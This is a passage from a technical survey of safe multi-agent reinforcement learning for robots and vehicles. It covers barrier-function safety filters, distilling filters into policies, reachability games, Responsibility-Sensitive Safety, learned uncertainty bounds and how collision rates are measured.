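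The theorem covers a single agent, and a perfect filter requires the full set of states from which violations can be avoided. Oh and colleagues note that exact methods for computing this set don't scale beyond six state dimensions. Three robots moving in a plane with momentum need eight dimensions, even if two are described relative to the third. A more restrictive filter can still keep a team safe, but then the policy can only perform as well as that filter allows.

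Two recent designs also keep the filter after training. *FAITH* (2026) leaves safety out of the task reward, so the policy adapts to the filter only through how the filter's interventions change the return. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robots for a competitive game, calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment. The policy then learns strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides.

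### The case for removing it

A central filter for a team has to correct all the agents' actions together. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026), this took 0.3 ms per step for three agents but 16.9 ms for twenty, a third of the 50 ms between control steps. The filter also needs every agent's state and proposed action before it can start, so the robots must communicate quickly and reliably. The trained policy took 0.6 ms per agent at every team size and needed no communication.

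This argument is strongest against central filters for large teams. With three agents, the filter adds almost no computing time. The decentralised Backup-Horizon filter took only 8 ms with 50 vehicles, though it still relied on broadcasts.

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) adds that noisy state estimates make filters hard to use on real robots. A filter that misjudges the distance to an obstacle can change safe actions or let unsafe ones through.

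A policy trained with a filter may also never learn to avoid unsafe actions itself. Oh and colleagues cite earlier work in which policies that did not account for the filter kept proposing unsafe actions, and the robot's motion oscillated as the filter repeatedly overrode them. If the filter then fails, for instance because a message arrives late, the robot may carry out those actions.

### Why a policy fails without its filter

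Suppose a robot approaches a stationary one. It is 0.15 m above the minimum distance, and the barrier condition is dh/dt ≥ −αh with α = 2 per second. The filter therefore limits its speed to 0.3 m/s. If the reward is the progress made per second, different proposals give these results:

| Proposed speed | Executed speed | Reward | Squared correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s | 0.2 | 0 |
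| 0.3 m/s | 0.3 m/s | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.3 m/s | 0.3 | 0.49 |
| 2.0 m/s | 0.3 m/s | 0.3 | 2.89 |

The last three proposals earn the same reward and lead to the same next state, so training doesn't favor 0.3 m/s over 2.0 m/s. Without the filter, however, a robot moving at 2.0 m/s would use up its 0.15 m in less than a tenth of a second. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant et al., 2025) calls this action aliasing and proves that an accurate critic gives all such proposals the same value, so it provides no signal to lead the policy back to the safe actions. An inaccurate critic can be worse, because value rises with speed up to 0.3 m/s and a network may wrongly extend that rise to higher speeds, which no robot has driven.

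Aliasing can lead to suboptimal actions even if the filter stays on. In a simplified quadrotor example, Markgraf and colleagues updated a policy for 50 steps using a critic trained with a filter on. The policy settled on an unsafe action, which the filter corrected to a suboptimal safe one. This limits the practical value of Oh and colleagues' theorem, which guarantees the best result only if the learning algorithm finds an optimal policy.

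Some methods treat the filter as the last layer of the policy and calculate how changing the proposed action would change the executed one. That doesn't solve the problem, because raising the proposed speed from 1.0 to 2.0 m/s has no effect on the executed speed. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty proportional to the squared correction in the last column. Fast proposals then receive a larger penalty than slow ones, although the robot's movement is the same. The penalty also changes the objective, so designers have to tune its weight.

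The other cause of failure is missing data. A filter that works well keeps the robots out of near-collisions, so the policy is never trained to get out of one. Once the filter is off, a small error can bring two robots closer together than they ever were in training. The policy's actions there are unreliable, and a bad one can bring the robots even closer.

### Putting the barrier condition into the reward

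CBF-RL combines a filter during training with a reward that discourages the policy from needing it. Let ν be the amount by which a proposed action violates the barrier condition:

ν = max(0, −αh − dh/dt).

Yang and colleagues add the following term to the task reward:

−ν + exp(−‖a_nom − a_safe‖² / σ²) − 1,

where a_nom is the proposed action, a_safe is the filter's correction and σ sets how quickly the penalty for a correction grows. In the example above, a proposal of 0.3 m/s costs nothing. A proposal of 1.0 m/s has ν = 0.7 and, with σ = 0.5, costs about 1.6 in total, before the designer's weighting. The robot still executes 0.3 m/s, but its policy now has a reason to propose that speed itself.

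They trained a simulated robot to reach a goal among obstacles and tested each version in 1,000 random scenes. The success rates were:

| Training | Tested with filter | Tested without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Barrier reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

Once the filter was removed, the policy trained with only a filter did worse than a policy that had never had one, as aliasing would predict. Most of the improvement came from the reward. Adding the filter to the reward prevented violations during training but raised success by less than one percentage point, which could be chance. With random disturbances in the motion, the combination of filter and reward did better, at 91.7% compared with 87.6% for the reward alone.

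Even the policy trained to work without the filter failed in 7.3% of scenes when the filter was removed, compared with 1.0% when it stayed on.

Yang and colleagues also trained a humanoid robot, which avoided obstacles without a filter even when its operator steered it towards them. It climbed steps 0.3 m high, which a policy trained without the barrier terms failed to climb. These tests all involve one robot among fixed obstacles, so they don't show whether two robots can learn from the reward to make room for each other.

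In *Beyond Safety Filtering*, Xu and Alrifaee (2026) train several connected vehicles at an intersection with a barrier reward and no filter. At each step, the algorithm checks the vehicles' joint actions against the barrier condition for every pair of vehicles and for the edges of the road. An action that meets the condition receives no penalty. A violation receives a penalty proportional to its size, up to a maximum of 1 at a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, for example, a violation of 0.05 receives a penalty of 0.25. The algorithm then averages each vehicle's penalties over its pairs, so in a group of six, a serious violation with one neighbour adds only a fifth of the maximum.

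Xu and Alrifaee compared this barrier reward with two common rewards, one based on distance and one on the time left before a collision. The test score added 1 for each vehicle that reached its exit in a minute, subtracted 1 for each collision and included a small penalty for rough driving. Averaged over all tested settings, the barrier reward scored 7.2, the time-based reward −2.3 and the distance-based reward −2.8. With their best settings, they scored 8.5, 7.7 and 4.5 respectively. The barrier reward's main advantage over the time-based reward is therefore that it needs less tuning.

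They also calculated how strongly a filter would have corrected the best policies. This measure was 1.3% for the barrier reward, 1.9% for the time-based reward and 10.0% for the distance-based one. So the policy had learned to meet the barrier condition most of the time, but they don't report a separate collision rate, and it can't be worked out from the score. A score of 8.5 could mean nine exits without a collision or 19 exits with ten. In the roundabout tests from the previous section, policies trained with a one-step barrier reward still had 0.71 collisions per kilometre without a filter.

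### Learning from executed actions and invented near-collisions

Gadipudi and colleagues address both causes of failure. They train with a central filter, then discard it and let each agent act on its own observations. This is a form of distillation, in which one system learns to reproduce the output of another. Deng and colleagues also train a network to imitate a filter's corrections, but only in states the agents have visited.

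To avoid aliasing, the critic learns only from the actions that the robots executed, not from the policy's unsafe proposals. It uses implicit Q-learning (IQL), a method for learning from recorded data. One network estimates the value of each executed action, and another estimates what a fairly good recorded action would achieve in the same state. The first estimate minus the second is the action's advantage, A. The policy imitates the executed actions, each with a weight proportional to exp(3A), so an action with an advantage of 0.5 counts about 20 times as much as one with an advantage of −0.5. Actions that the filter corrected receive extra weight.

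To fill the gap in the data, the algorithm makes up dangerous states. In each update it draws 256 joint states, of which:

- 40% place agents within 0.6 m of an obstacle, a wall or one another, and moving towards it,
- 30% come from recorded experience,
- 30% are recorded states with random shifts in position and, for robots with momentum, in velocity.

In each state, a simple controller proposes an action that moves the robot towards the goal, with a sideways component near obstacles to prevent deadlock. The filter corrects this action, and the policy learns to output the corrected version. No robot executes these actions, so the agents can learn from near-collisions without experiencing them.

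The finished policy uses an attention network similar to those in graph barrier functions, so it can handle any number of neighbours. It receives each neighbour's distance in the same form as the filter's barrier function.

### How an imitation error limits the distance

The policy won't copy the filter perfectly. Gadipudi and colleagues prove that, for single integrators, a bounded error can reduce the safety margin only by a bounded amount, however long the robots run. From here on, let ν be the largest violation of the barrier condition at any step. If a step lasts Δt and γ = αΔt, then

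h(sₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − γ) h(sₜ) − νΔt.

Each step can take away at most νΔt beyond what the barrier condition allows, but the factor 1 − γ shrinks the effect of earlier errors. If h starts at zero or above, the total effect is at most

νΔt (1 + (1 − γ) + (1 − γ)² + …) = νΔt/γ = ν/α,

so h ≥ −ν/α at every step.

Suppose α = 2 per second and the filter keeps an extra 0.05 m beyond the distance at which robots touch. The robots will not collide as long as ν stays below 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 m/s. If ν were exactly 0.1 m/s and the step lasted 0.05 s, robots starting at h = 0 would be 0.5 cm closer after one step and 3.3 cm closer after ten, but never more than 5 cm closer. The distance levels off because the barrier condition requires the robots to move apart once h is negative. At h = −0.05 m it requires them to separate at 0.1 m/s, so a policy that falls short by 0.1 m/s keeps the distance constant.

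The experiments with single integrators used α = 3 and larger margins, which allow violations of up to 0.6 m/s between two agents and 0.225 m/s near an obstacle.

The training error in turn limits ν. In a given state, the violation for an obstacle or wall is at most the difference between the policy's joint action and the filter's, and the violation for a pair of agents is at most √2 times that difference. Any violation in the filter's own action must be added to these limits.

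An agent with only local observations can't copy the central filter exactly, because the filter's correction also depends on what the neighbour proposes. It can still keep to a fixed half of the pair constraint, as the two robots on a line do in the introduction. In the example with the 0.05 m margin, no two agents collide if each keeps the violation of its own half below 0.05 m/s.

### Results without the filter

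Gadipudi and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 10 m square. The agents started on a circle with their goals on the opposite side, so they all had to cross the middle, which also contained obstacles. Agents with local sensing had no collisions in 1,800 episodes with one or three agents. Agents that observed the whole scene did worse in the hardest setting, colliding in 7% to 8% of episodes, because they cut through narrow gaps where agents with local sensing waited.

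They then removed parts of the method, using double integrators with local sensing. The first figure in each cell is the share of episodes with a collision, and the second is the share of agents that reached their goals, which could also happen after a collision:

| Training | 3 agents, 4 obstacles | 16 agents, 2 obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| SAC alone | 98.3% / 100% | 100% / 99.7% |
| IQL without distillation | 8.0% / 99.9% | 100% / 99.9% |
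| SAC with distillation | 0% / 95.4% | 13.0% / 99.6% |
| Distillation alone | 0% / 93.2% | 2.0% / 92.6% |
| IQL with distillation | 0% / 93.4% | 7.0% / 99.6% |

All of these policies were trained with three agents. In that setting, learning only from executed actions cut collisions from 98.3% to 8.0%, which suggests that aliasing had caused most of the collisions. It made no difference with 16 agents, where crowding produced states that were missing from the training data.

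Every version with distillation avoided collisions in the training setting, even the one that did not learn from reward, so distillation accounts for most of the safety. Reward learning mainly helped the larger team reach its goals, but also increased collisions. Doubling the weight of distillation from its standard setting reduced collisions among 16 agents from 7.0% to 1.3% without reducing the goals reached.

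The researchers also adapted CBF-RL to teams. With three double-integrator agents, the agents collided in 23% to 67% of episodes, and with four obstacles they rarely reached their goals even with the filter on. These poor results may be partly due to limited tuning, since the researchers tried only three weights for the barrier reward and trained once with each. They also used SAC for training, whereas Yang and colleagues had used another algorithm.

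Without further training, the distilled policies worked in teams of up to 20 agents. Teams of up to eight had no collisions. When starts and goals were random, collisions occurred in fewer than 1% of episodes for teams of up to 16, and in 3.3% for teams of 20. In the circle, where all agents cross at once, collisions occurred only in teams of more than 12 and mostly involved obstacles, for which the safety margin was smaller.

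In flight tests with three or five small drones, every drone reached its goal without contact in 17 of 18 flights. A motion-capture system supplied the positions, so the drones did not have to rely on their own sensors, and a laptop ran the policies. In the failed flight, two drones met in a narrow opening and touched. They had followed their commands accurately, but the policy had steered them into each other, which is the kind of error a working filter is meant to catch.

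### Where the proof stops

The limit on h holds only if ν stays small in the states that the robots actually reach, whereas training measures the error in recorded and invented states. Gadipudi and colleagues connect the two with a coverage assumption: the robots may visit any region of states at most C times as often as training samples it. The probability of a collision on a given constraint at a given step is then at most

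C × (average of ν²) / (α × margin)²,

where ν now stands for the violation in each sampled state.

This bound is too loose to certify a policy. Suppose the typical violation is 0.05 m/s, about what the researchers measured for a team of five single integrators, and C is 8, the highest value they found for pairs. With their settings, the bound is 5.6% per step for each pair. Over an episode of up to 1,000 steps, this adds up to more than 100%, so the bound rules out nothing. In the test, only 0.7% of that team's episodes had a collision.

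The training error may still be a useful warning sign. Across 21 single-integrator policies, those with larger distillation errors tended to collide more, with a rank correlation of 0.86. But the training error can't account for a change in team size after training. When a single-integrator policy ran with 16 agents, the typical violation rose to 0.17 m/s, more than three times its value in the training states, and 16.3% of episodes had a collision.

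The gap is more serious for double integrators, because the comparison of training methods, the transfer to 20 agents and the flights all used them. The proof for these robots includes an extra error term that grows with the length of the control step. In simulated sideways approaches, this error used up 0.08 to 0.10 m of a 0.10 m margin, leaving almost no room for mistakes by the policy. Even the training filter has no guarantee for double integrators, because it needs a slack variable. The researchers recorded no collisions in training, but they rely on tests to assess the safety of these robots.

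A team could also train its policy to be safe and keep a smaller filter. Each agent can calculate its half of every violation from its own observations, and Gadipudi and colleagues plan to monitor this during operation. An agent that can detect a violation could also correct its action without a central computer. Local filters can be overcautious and run into conflicts, but a well-trained policy would rarely need one. The CBF-RL results suggest that the filter would prevent some of the remaining failures.

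## What can be guaranteed about agents outside one's control

Trained policies and filters both rely on an assumption about what neighbouring agents will do. An operator can make that assumption true within its own fleet by installing the same software on every robot. Pedestrians, human drivers and other companies' robots don't run that software, so the designer has to assume how they will behave, and this assumption determines how cautiously a robot must move.

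Take the two robots with momentum from the introduction, which are 4 m apart, must stay at least 1 m apart and can each accelerate or brake at 1 m/s². Their highest safe closing speed depends on what the first robot assumes about the second:

| Assumption about the second robot | Highest safe closing speed |
|---|---|
| It also brakes | 3.5 m/s |
| It keeps its velocity | 2.4 m/s |
| It may accelerate towards the first robot | 0 m/s |

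In the last case, the second robot's acceleration cancels the first one's braking, so the gap keeps closing at the same speed. ASRL's filter uses the middle assumption, which is convenient but often false. Most methods that aim for guarantees assume one of four things about other agents: they cooperate, they may do anything physically possible, they obey stated rules, or they behave like the agents in recorded data.

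### Others cooperate

Guarantees are strongest when the agents cooperate. Xu and colleagues' Backup-Horizon filter keeps a group of vehicles safe if they all run it and their broadcasts arrive without delay. The proof doesn't cover a group in which one vehicle doesn't run the filter. If the two robots above approach each other at 3 m/s and only one brakes, they are still closing at 1.7 m/s when they reach the minimum distance.

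Garg and colleagues call a method distributed if agents send each other information, and decentralised if each relies only on its own sensors. With a distributed method, a robot can detect that an unfamiliar agent is sending nothing and slow down in time. With a decentralised method, the robot may not find out that a neighbour isn't cooperating until the neighbour fails to brake.

### Others may do their worst

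Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can guarantee safety without the other agent's cooperation because it treats the encounter as a pursuit game. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, describe two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. In the game, the first aircraft steers to avoid a violation and the second steers to cause one. The backward reachable set is the set of states from which the second aircraft can force a violation. If the first aircraft starts outside this set and steers correctly, it stays safe whatever the other does.

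Let g(s) be the current safety margin, a the ego agent's action, b the other agent's action and f the model that gives the next state. In discrete time, the solution of the game is a function V with

V(s) = min{ g(s), max over a of min over b of V(f(s, a, b)) }.

V(s) is the smallest margin that the ego agent will have from now on if both sides play optimally. The minimum over b comes after the maximum over a, so the opponent chooses its action knowing the ego agent's current action. If the ego agent dodges left, the opponent can go left too. Real drivers rarely have this advantage, but a guarantee that holds against such an opponent also holds against a weaker one.

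A computer can solve the equation by starting with V = g and updating it repeatedly. Suppose a robot can back away by up to 1 m per step and a pursuer can advance by up to 2 m. V then starts at the robot's margin and falls by 1 m with each update. A robot with a margin of 3 m is therefore safe for three steps, but no margin keeps it safe forever because the pursuer is faster.

*Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving* (2020) applies the pursuit game to traffic, with a human-driven car as the pursuer. The robot car considers a range of controls the human might use. A narrower range leaves the robot more room to maneuver, but the guarantee no longer covers a driver who acts outside that range.

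### Why the game is hard to solve

The standard method stores V on a grid that covers every combination of values of the state variables. *HJ-Gauss* (2026) uses a classical game between two cars that drive at constant speed and have a limited turning rate. Its state has three dimensions, two for relative position and one for relative heading. With 100 values per dimension, the grid has a million points. For two robots with momentum in a plane, the relative state has four dimensions and the grid needs 100 million points. For three such robots, it has eight dimensions and the grid needs 10¹⁶ points.

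A coarser grid saves time but loses accuracy. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (2023) solved a four-dimensional pursuit game on grids with 15 and 35 points per dimension, or about 51,000 and 1.5 million points in total. Its own method avoids the grid but works only for linear systems.

Exact solutions are therefore mostly limited to pairs of agents, so leaky corners remain a problem in larger groups. *Reachability-based Safe Planning for Multi-Vehicle Systems with Multiple Targets* (2021) extends safety to any number of vehicles by dividing them into teams, but it requires the vehicles to cooperate.

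### Learning to play the worst case

Adversarial reinforcement learning replaces the grid with neural networks that play against each other. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, first prove that the exact V is a barrier function. Its safe set is the largest possible, because it contains every state from which some controller can withstand all permitted disturbances. Their filter works like other barrier filters, but its condition can be written as

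min over b of Q(s, a, b) ≥ (1 − γ) V(s),

where Q(s, a, b) is either the current margin or the value V of the next state, whichever is smaller. Some action always meets this condition in the safe set, because the best evasive action preserves all of V even against the worst disturbance.

Training approximates Q with three networks. A critic estimates Q from simulated steps, a controller learns actions that raise it, and an adversary learns disturbances that lower it. The adversary learns faster than the controller so that its reply stays close to the best possible one. An adversary trained against only one controller may reply badly to unfamiliar actions, so the researchers train it further against controllers saved during several training runs. The finished filter uses this adversary's reply instead of searching for the minimum over b. The method needs a simulator but not the simulator's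 equations.

For a pendulum, which is simple enough that the exact safe set can be computed on a grid, the learned safe set nearly matched the exact one. The researchers also simulated a four-legged robot with a 36-dimensional state while an adversary pushed its torso with up to 50 N of force. The robot stayed safe in all 50 trials with the learned filter, compared with 38% of trials with a filter that switches to a fallback policy at the last moment and 16% with no filter.

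The exact V guarantees safety against every permitted disturbance, but the learned version's guarantee is only local. If no similar adversary policy is worse for the robot, a filter that withstands the learned adversary also withstands the similar ones. A very different attack could still succeed, and the 50 trials don't test this because they used the same adversary that the filter relies on for its predictions. Oh and colleagues suggest verifying the networks separately after training. Their adversary is a force on a single robot, so they have yet to show how well the method works against another moving agent.

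### Others obey the rules

Planning for the worst case can make driving impossible. A car on a busy motorway may have vehicles on all sides, and no action can guarantee that none will hit it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, argue that a car could avoid such positions only by staying in the car park. They therefore aim for the weaker goal of a car that never causes an accident, rather than one that is never in an accident.

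Their approach grew out of an earlier paper, *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016), which explains why a penalty for crashes isn't enough. Suppose ordinary runs earn a reward between −1 and 1, and the goal is at most one crash in a billion runs. The penalty must be much larger than a billion, or a reckless policy may earn more than a careful one. With a penalty of 10 billion, the variance of the reward is about 10¹¹, so the rare crashes obscure everything else the policy could learn from. Training would also need about a billion runs to include a single crash.

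They therefore divide the controller into two parts. The learned part outputs "desires": a target speed, a position across the lanes and, for each other vehicle, whether to go first, give way or keep clear. The other part, a planner that doesn't learn, turns these desires into penalties and finds the path for the next second that has the lowest total penalty and meets hard safety constraints. For instance, giving way means reaching the crossing point at least 0.5 s after the other vehicle, so a path that gets there only 0.2 s after it is penalized. The hard constraints forbid leaving the road or coming close to a point on another vehicle's predicted path at about the time that vehicle would reach it.

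The researchers demonstrated this design in a simulated double merge, where cars arrive from two sides and many have to cross to the other. They used proprietary software and describe the result as a demonstration, not a reproducible experiment. The hard constraints depend on predicted paths, so they don't protect the car from a driver who behaves unexpectedly.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

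The 2017 paper replaces such predictions with explicit limits on what a driver may expect of others. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is based on the legal duty to take reasonable care. For a car that follows another, the minimum distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during that time and must then brake at b_r or more. The front car may brake at up to b_f.

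Suppose both cars drive at 15 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s² and b_r = 4 m/s². The rear car may travel 7.9 m before it starts to brake and another 34.0 m before it stops. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 14.1 m, so the rear car must start 7.9 + 34.0 − 14.1 = 27.8 m behind. Other assumptions about the front car give:

| Hardest braking expected of the front car | Following distance | Time gap |
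|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 13.8 m | 0.9 s |
| 8 m/s² | 27.8 m | 1.9 s |
| No limit | 41.9 m | 2.8 s |

If the distance falls below this minimum, the rear car must make the "proper response", which here means braking at b_r or more after the response time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if every car responds properly, there are no collisions on a multi-lane road where all lanes follow the same course. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies RSS for cars in the same lane, driving in the same direction or towards each other.

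RSS also avoids many conflicts between the constraints for different pairs of cars. A car never has to speed up because another is approaching from behind, so its duty to brake for the car ahead can't contradict a duty to the car behind. It can therefore calculate its limit for each neighbour separately and apply the strictest. Contradictions can still arise where differently shaped routes meet, such as at roundabouts and junctions, so RSS needs right-of-way rules there.

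The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than expected. Suppose the rear car follows at 13.8 m because it expects at most 4 m/s², but the front car brakes at 8 m/s². If the rear car does only what the rules require, it hits the stationary car at 10.6 m/s, or 38 km/h. As *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) explains, RSS assigns responsibility to an agent that broke the rules for a proper response. Here that is the front car, but assigning responsibility does not protect the people in either vehicle. A higher limit on b_f would make such crashes rarer but reduce the number of cars a road can carry. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values.

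If another driver doesn't respond properly, RSS also requires the car to look for an evasive manoeuvre that doesn't violate its duties to anyone else, though there may be no manoeuvre that works. The car plans the manoeuvre by assuming that the other driver's current motion will continue.

### Others behave like the recorded data

Data can supply a limit that regulators would otherwise have to choose. If recordings showed that 95% of drivers brake at no more than 5 m/s², the RSS formula would give a following distance of 19.4 m. However, one driver in twenty may brake harder than this limit.

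In *Safe Multi-Agent Interaction through Robust Control Barrier Functions with Learned Uncertainties*, Cheng, Khojasteh and colleagues put such learned limits into a barrier filter. The filter uses the same braking margin as ASRL, with a simple motion model for each neighbour. A Gaussian process, which predicts a value and its uncertainty, learns how far the neighbours' real movements deviate from the model. The researchers tune it on recorded interactions, and it updates its predictions as the robot observes its neighbours. It gives a range that should contain the deviation with probability 1 − δ, and the filter requires the barrier condition to hold for every deviation in that range. The filter's optimisation problem is still a quadratic program.

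They tested the filter in 1,000 simulated scenes with 3 to 12 other agents, about half of which did not try to avoid anyone. With δ = 0.05, the robot collided in 1.5% of scenes, compared with 15.0% for the same filter without learned uncertainty. In scenes without a collision, the robot kept about the same distance from other agents with both filters, so the improvement did not come from extra caution.

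The theorem guarantees safety with probability at least 1 − δ, but its proof covers the uncertainty at only a single step, and the risk accumulates over a run. An agent can behave outside its predicted range without necessarily causing a collision, which helps explain why the measured collision rate for whole runs is still low. The proof also requires that the robot can accelerate in any direction relative to its neighbours, but a parked car, for example, can't accelerate sideways.

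A more serious problem is the assumption that deviations follow a normal distribution. Suppose 95% of pedestrians cross at 1.5 m/s and 5% stop in the road. A normal distribution with the same average and spread puts 99.7% of speeds between 0.4 and 2.4 m/s. That range excludes the 5% who stop. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may not hold and leave behaviour with several distinct outcomes to future work.

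Conformal prediction can bound prediction errors without assuming they are normally distributed. For example, a designer records the paths of 99 pedestrians and measures the largest deviation of each from its predicted path. The 95th smallest of these deviations becomes the safety radius. If the next pedestrian comes from the same population, their path stays within this radius of the prediction with at least 95% probability.

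### When the robot changes the data

A learned distribution describes how people behave around the robot that collected the data. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) points out that recordings of pedestrians crossing in front of a slow car don't predict what pedestrians will do when the car accelerates. The safety radius determines the car's plan, the plan changes how pedestrians behave, and their behaviour changes the radius the car needs.

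The method starts with a radius large enough to be safe, such as 2 m, and then updates the plan gradually. The car drives the current plan repeatedly and measures a new radius from the results. Before changing the plan, the method adds an allowance to the radius for how much the pedestrians might react to the change, so the guarantee also holds for the new plan before the car has driven it. Suppose the measured radius is 1.2 m, and each change of 1 m/s² in the car's acceleration can shift a pedestrian's path by at most 0.5 m. If the new plan changes the acceleration by at most 0.4 m/s², the radius must be at least 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.4 m.

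The method requires a known limit on how strongly people react. No such limit exists if a pedestrian deciding whether to cross may change their mind because of a tiny difference in the car's speed. The method also needs a lot of data. By the paper's formula, a 5% risk with 95% confidence in the calibration requires at least 600 runs with each plan. That is feasible for a shuttle that passes the same crossing every day, but not for a car on an unfamiliar street.

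*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) also recalibrates repeatedly and gives conditions under which the process converges. In simulations with two and three agents, it improved success rates by up to 9.6% compared with other conformal methods. Behaviour can also change for reasons unrelated to the robot. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists traffic density, visibility and social norms as possible causes, so data from quiet daytime streets may be misleading at rush hour or in another country.

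Learned predictions are safer to use when the guarantee doesn't depend on them. A car could use them to decide when to merge or whom to let through, while a separate constraint enforces the RSS distance. A wrong prediction would then usually only cause a delay, and the guarantee would depend on whether other drivers stay within the limits RSS assumes.

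## Where the methods have been tested and how far the results carry

Most tests of learned multi-agent controllers take place in simulators, where the researchers also decide how the other agents behave. Only data from real traffic can show how pedestrians and other drivers behave. Usually every simulated agent runs a copy of the same policy, which is much closer to a warehouse fleet under one operator than to street traffic.

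### What each environment demands

Gu and colleagues tested MACPO on Safe multi-agent MuJoCo, which builds on a physics simulator for jointed bodies. Its agents are parts of one robot, such as the legs of the simulated ant. They have to coordinate because a push from one leg moves the whole body, but they can't drift into each other's path as two drones can. The safety limit usually applies to the whole body, for example to its speed or its distance from an unsafe area. These tasks mainly test how well agents control one body together, and they provide little evidence about pair constraints.

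Particle worlds reduce each agent to a disc on a flat surface with simple equations of motion. Agents can get in each other's way, but how often depends on the layout. Gadipudi and colleagues use agents with a radius of 0.15 m in a 10 m square, so even 20 of them cover only 1.4% of the floor. With random starts and goals, many pairs never come close, so the circle layout is a much harder test with the same number of agents. The simulator also generates new obstacles for every episode, and some gaps are too narrow for an agent to pass through. With three agents and four obstacles, only about 95% of agents reached their goals even with the filter on, which may be the highest rate possible in those scenes.

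Lidar navigation tasks add limited sensing, since agents detect obstacles with simulated laser beams and observe other agents only within a certain radius. Zhang and colleagues tested DGPPO on four such tasks. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* uses the same four to test HMM, along with two simulated drone tasks. The tasks differ in difficulty. Without a filter, 32% of agents stayed safe when they had to cover a set of goals, compared with 74% in both drone tasks, so a safety rate of 90% would be a much larger improvement in the goal-covering task than in the drone tasks.

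DGPPO's other tasks include some in which agents move an object together, which involves physical contact. HMM's developers consider their method less suitable for such work, so success at navigation doesn't carry over to robots that lift or push a load as a team.

SigmaRL, the traffic simulator of Xu and colleagues, involves the closest interaction. Cars 4.6 m long and 2 m wide drive at up to 50 km/h on a roundabout map from the rounD drone recordings and an intersection map from the inD drone recordings. They merge into and leave the roundabout, and they cross and turn in narrow lanes at the intersection. In the first three stages of the study, a car that reaches its exit starts again on a new random route, so the traffic never thins out. These stages use only the maps from the recordings, and recorded vehicles appear only in the comparison with human drivers.

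Berducci and colleagues tested their method in F1TENTH racing, which requires overtaking at speed, and in a simulated crowd. The crowd is the better test of close interaction because the training opponents in the racing task did not react to the ego car.

Physical tests usually use small quadrotors. Results listed under a drone's name may still come from simulation alone, as in HMM's "CrazyFlie" task, which is named after a real quadrotor.

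### The principal methods side by side

| Method | Environment | Agents in training | Largest test | Physical test | Safety measure | Source of the other agents' behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | Parts of one body; two arms | Set by the task | Same as training | None | Accumulated cost | Learn together |
| Factored shields | Grid maps; navigation | 2 or 4 | 4 | None | Number of collisions | Learn together behind shields |
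| Def-MARL | Simulated navigation | 3 or 8 | 512 | 2 to 7 drones | Agents safe for the whole run | Same policy |
| DGPPO | Lidar navigation; moving objects | 3 to 7 | 7 | None | Agents safe for the whole run | Same policy |
| HJB-GNN | Navigation among obstacles | 8 | 1,024 | 8 drones | Share of agents safe | Same policy |
| HMM | Lidar navigation; simulated drones | 3 | 21 | None | Agents safe for the whole run | Same policy |
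| ASRL | Crowd; F1TENTH racing | 1 learner, 2 to 6 others | 9 or more opponents | None | Runs with a collision; rank in larger races | Fixed controllers |
| Backup-Horizon filter | SigmaRL | 12 or 16 | 50 | None | Collisions per kilometre | Same policy and filter |
| Filter distillation | 10 m square | 3 | 20 | 3 or 5 drones | Episodes with a collision | Same policy |

The largest tests involve hundreds of copies of one policy, so they show that a method can handle many neighbours but not that it can handle unfamiliar ones. Among these methods, only ASRL was tested with agents that had their own controllers, and its tests with the most opponents measured rank instead of collisions.

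### One collision, five safety figures

The safety measures in the table differ so much that nobody can rank the methods by their published figures. Suppose ten vehicles drive together in 100 runs. Each run lasts 60 seconds, and each vehicle covers 0.5 km in it. In one of the runs, two vehicles overlap for one second. The same event gives these results:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
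| Runs with a collision | 1 of 100 | 1% |
| Agents unsafe at some point in a run | 2 of 1,000 | 0.2% |
| Share of driving time spent in collision | 2 of 60,000 vehicle-seconds | 0.003% |
| Collisions per kilometre, counted once per vehicle | 2 in 500 km | 0.004 |
| Average cost per run, at 1 per vehicle for each unsafe 0.1 s | 20 in 100 runs | 0.2 |

A developer could describe this controller as 99%, 99.8% or 99.997% safe. To convert one figure into another, a reader needs to know how many agents each collision involved, how long it lasted and whether collisions came in clusters. Papers rarely report these details.

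Studies also differ in how they count collisions. Xu and colleagues include contact with a lane boundary, and count a collision between two vehicles twice. Most of the one-step filters they tested failed mainly at lane boundaries, so many of the collisions counted for those filters involved no other vehicle. The total also depends on what happens after a collision. In SigmaRL, a vehicle that collides starts again elsewhere, which prevents one long overlap from dominating the total. A method that adds up cost at every step would penalise that overlap heavily.

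### Baselines that a rival has tuned

Researchers normally run the competing methods themselves and may not find the best settings for them. For example, Gadipudi and colleagues tried three weights for the barrier reward in CBF-RL, and the largest gave the fewest collisions. A larger weight might have reduced collisions further, though perhaps even fewer agents would have reached their goals.

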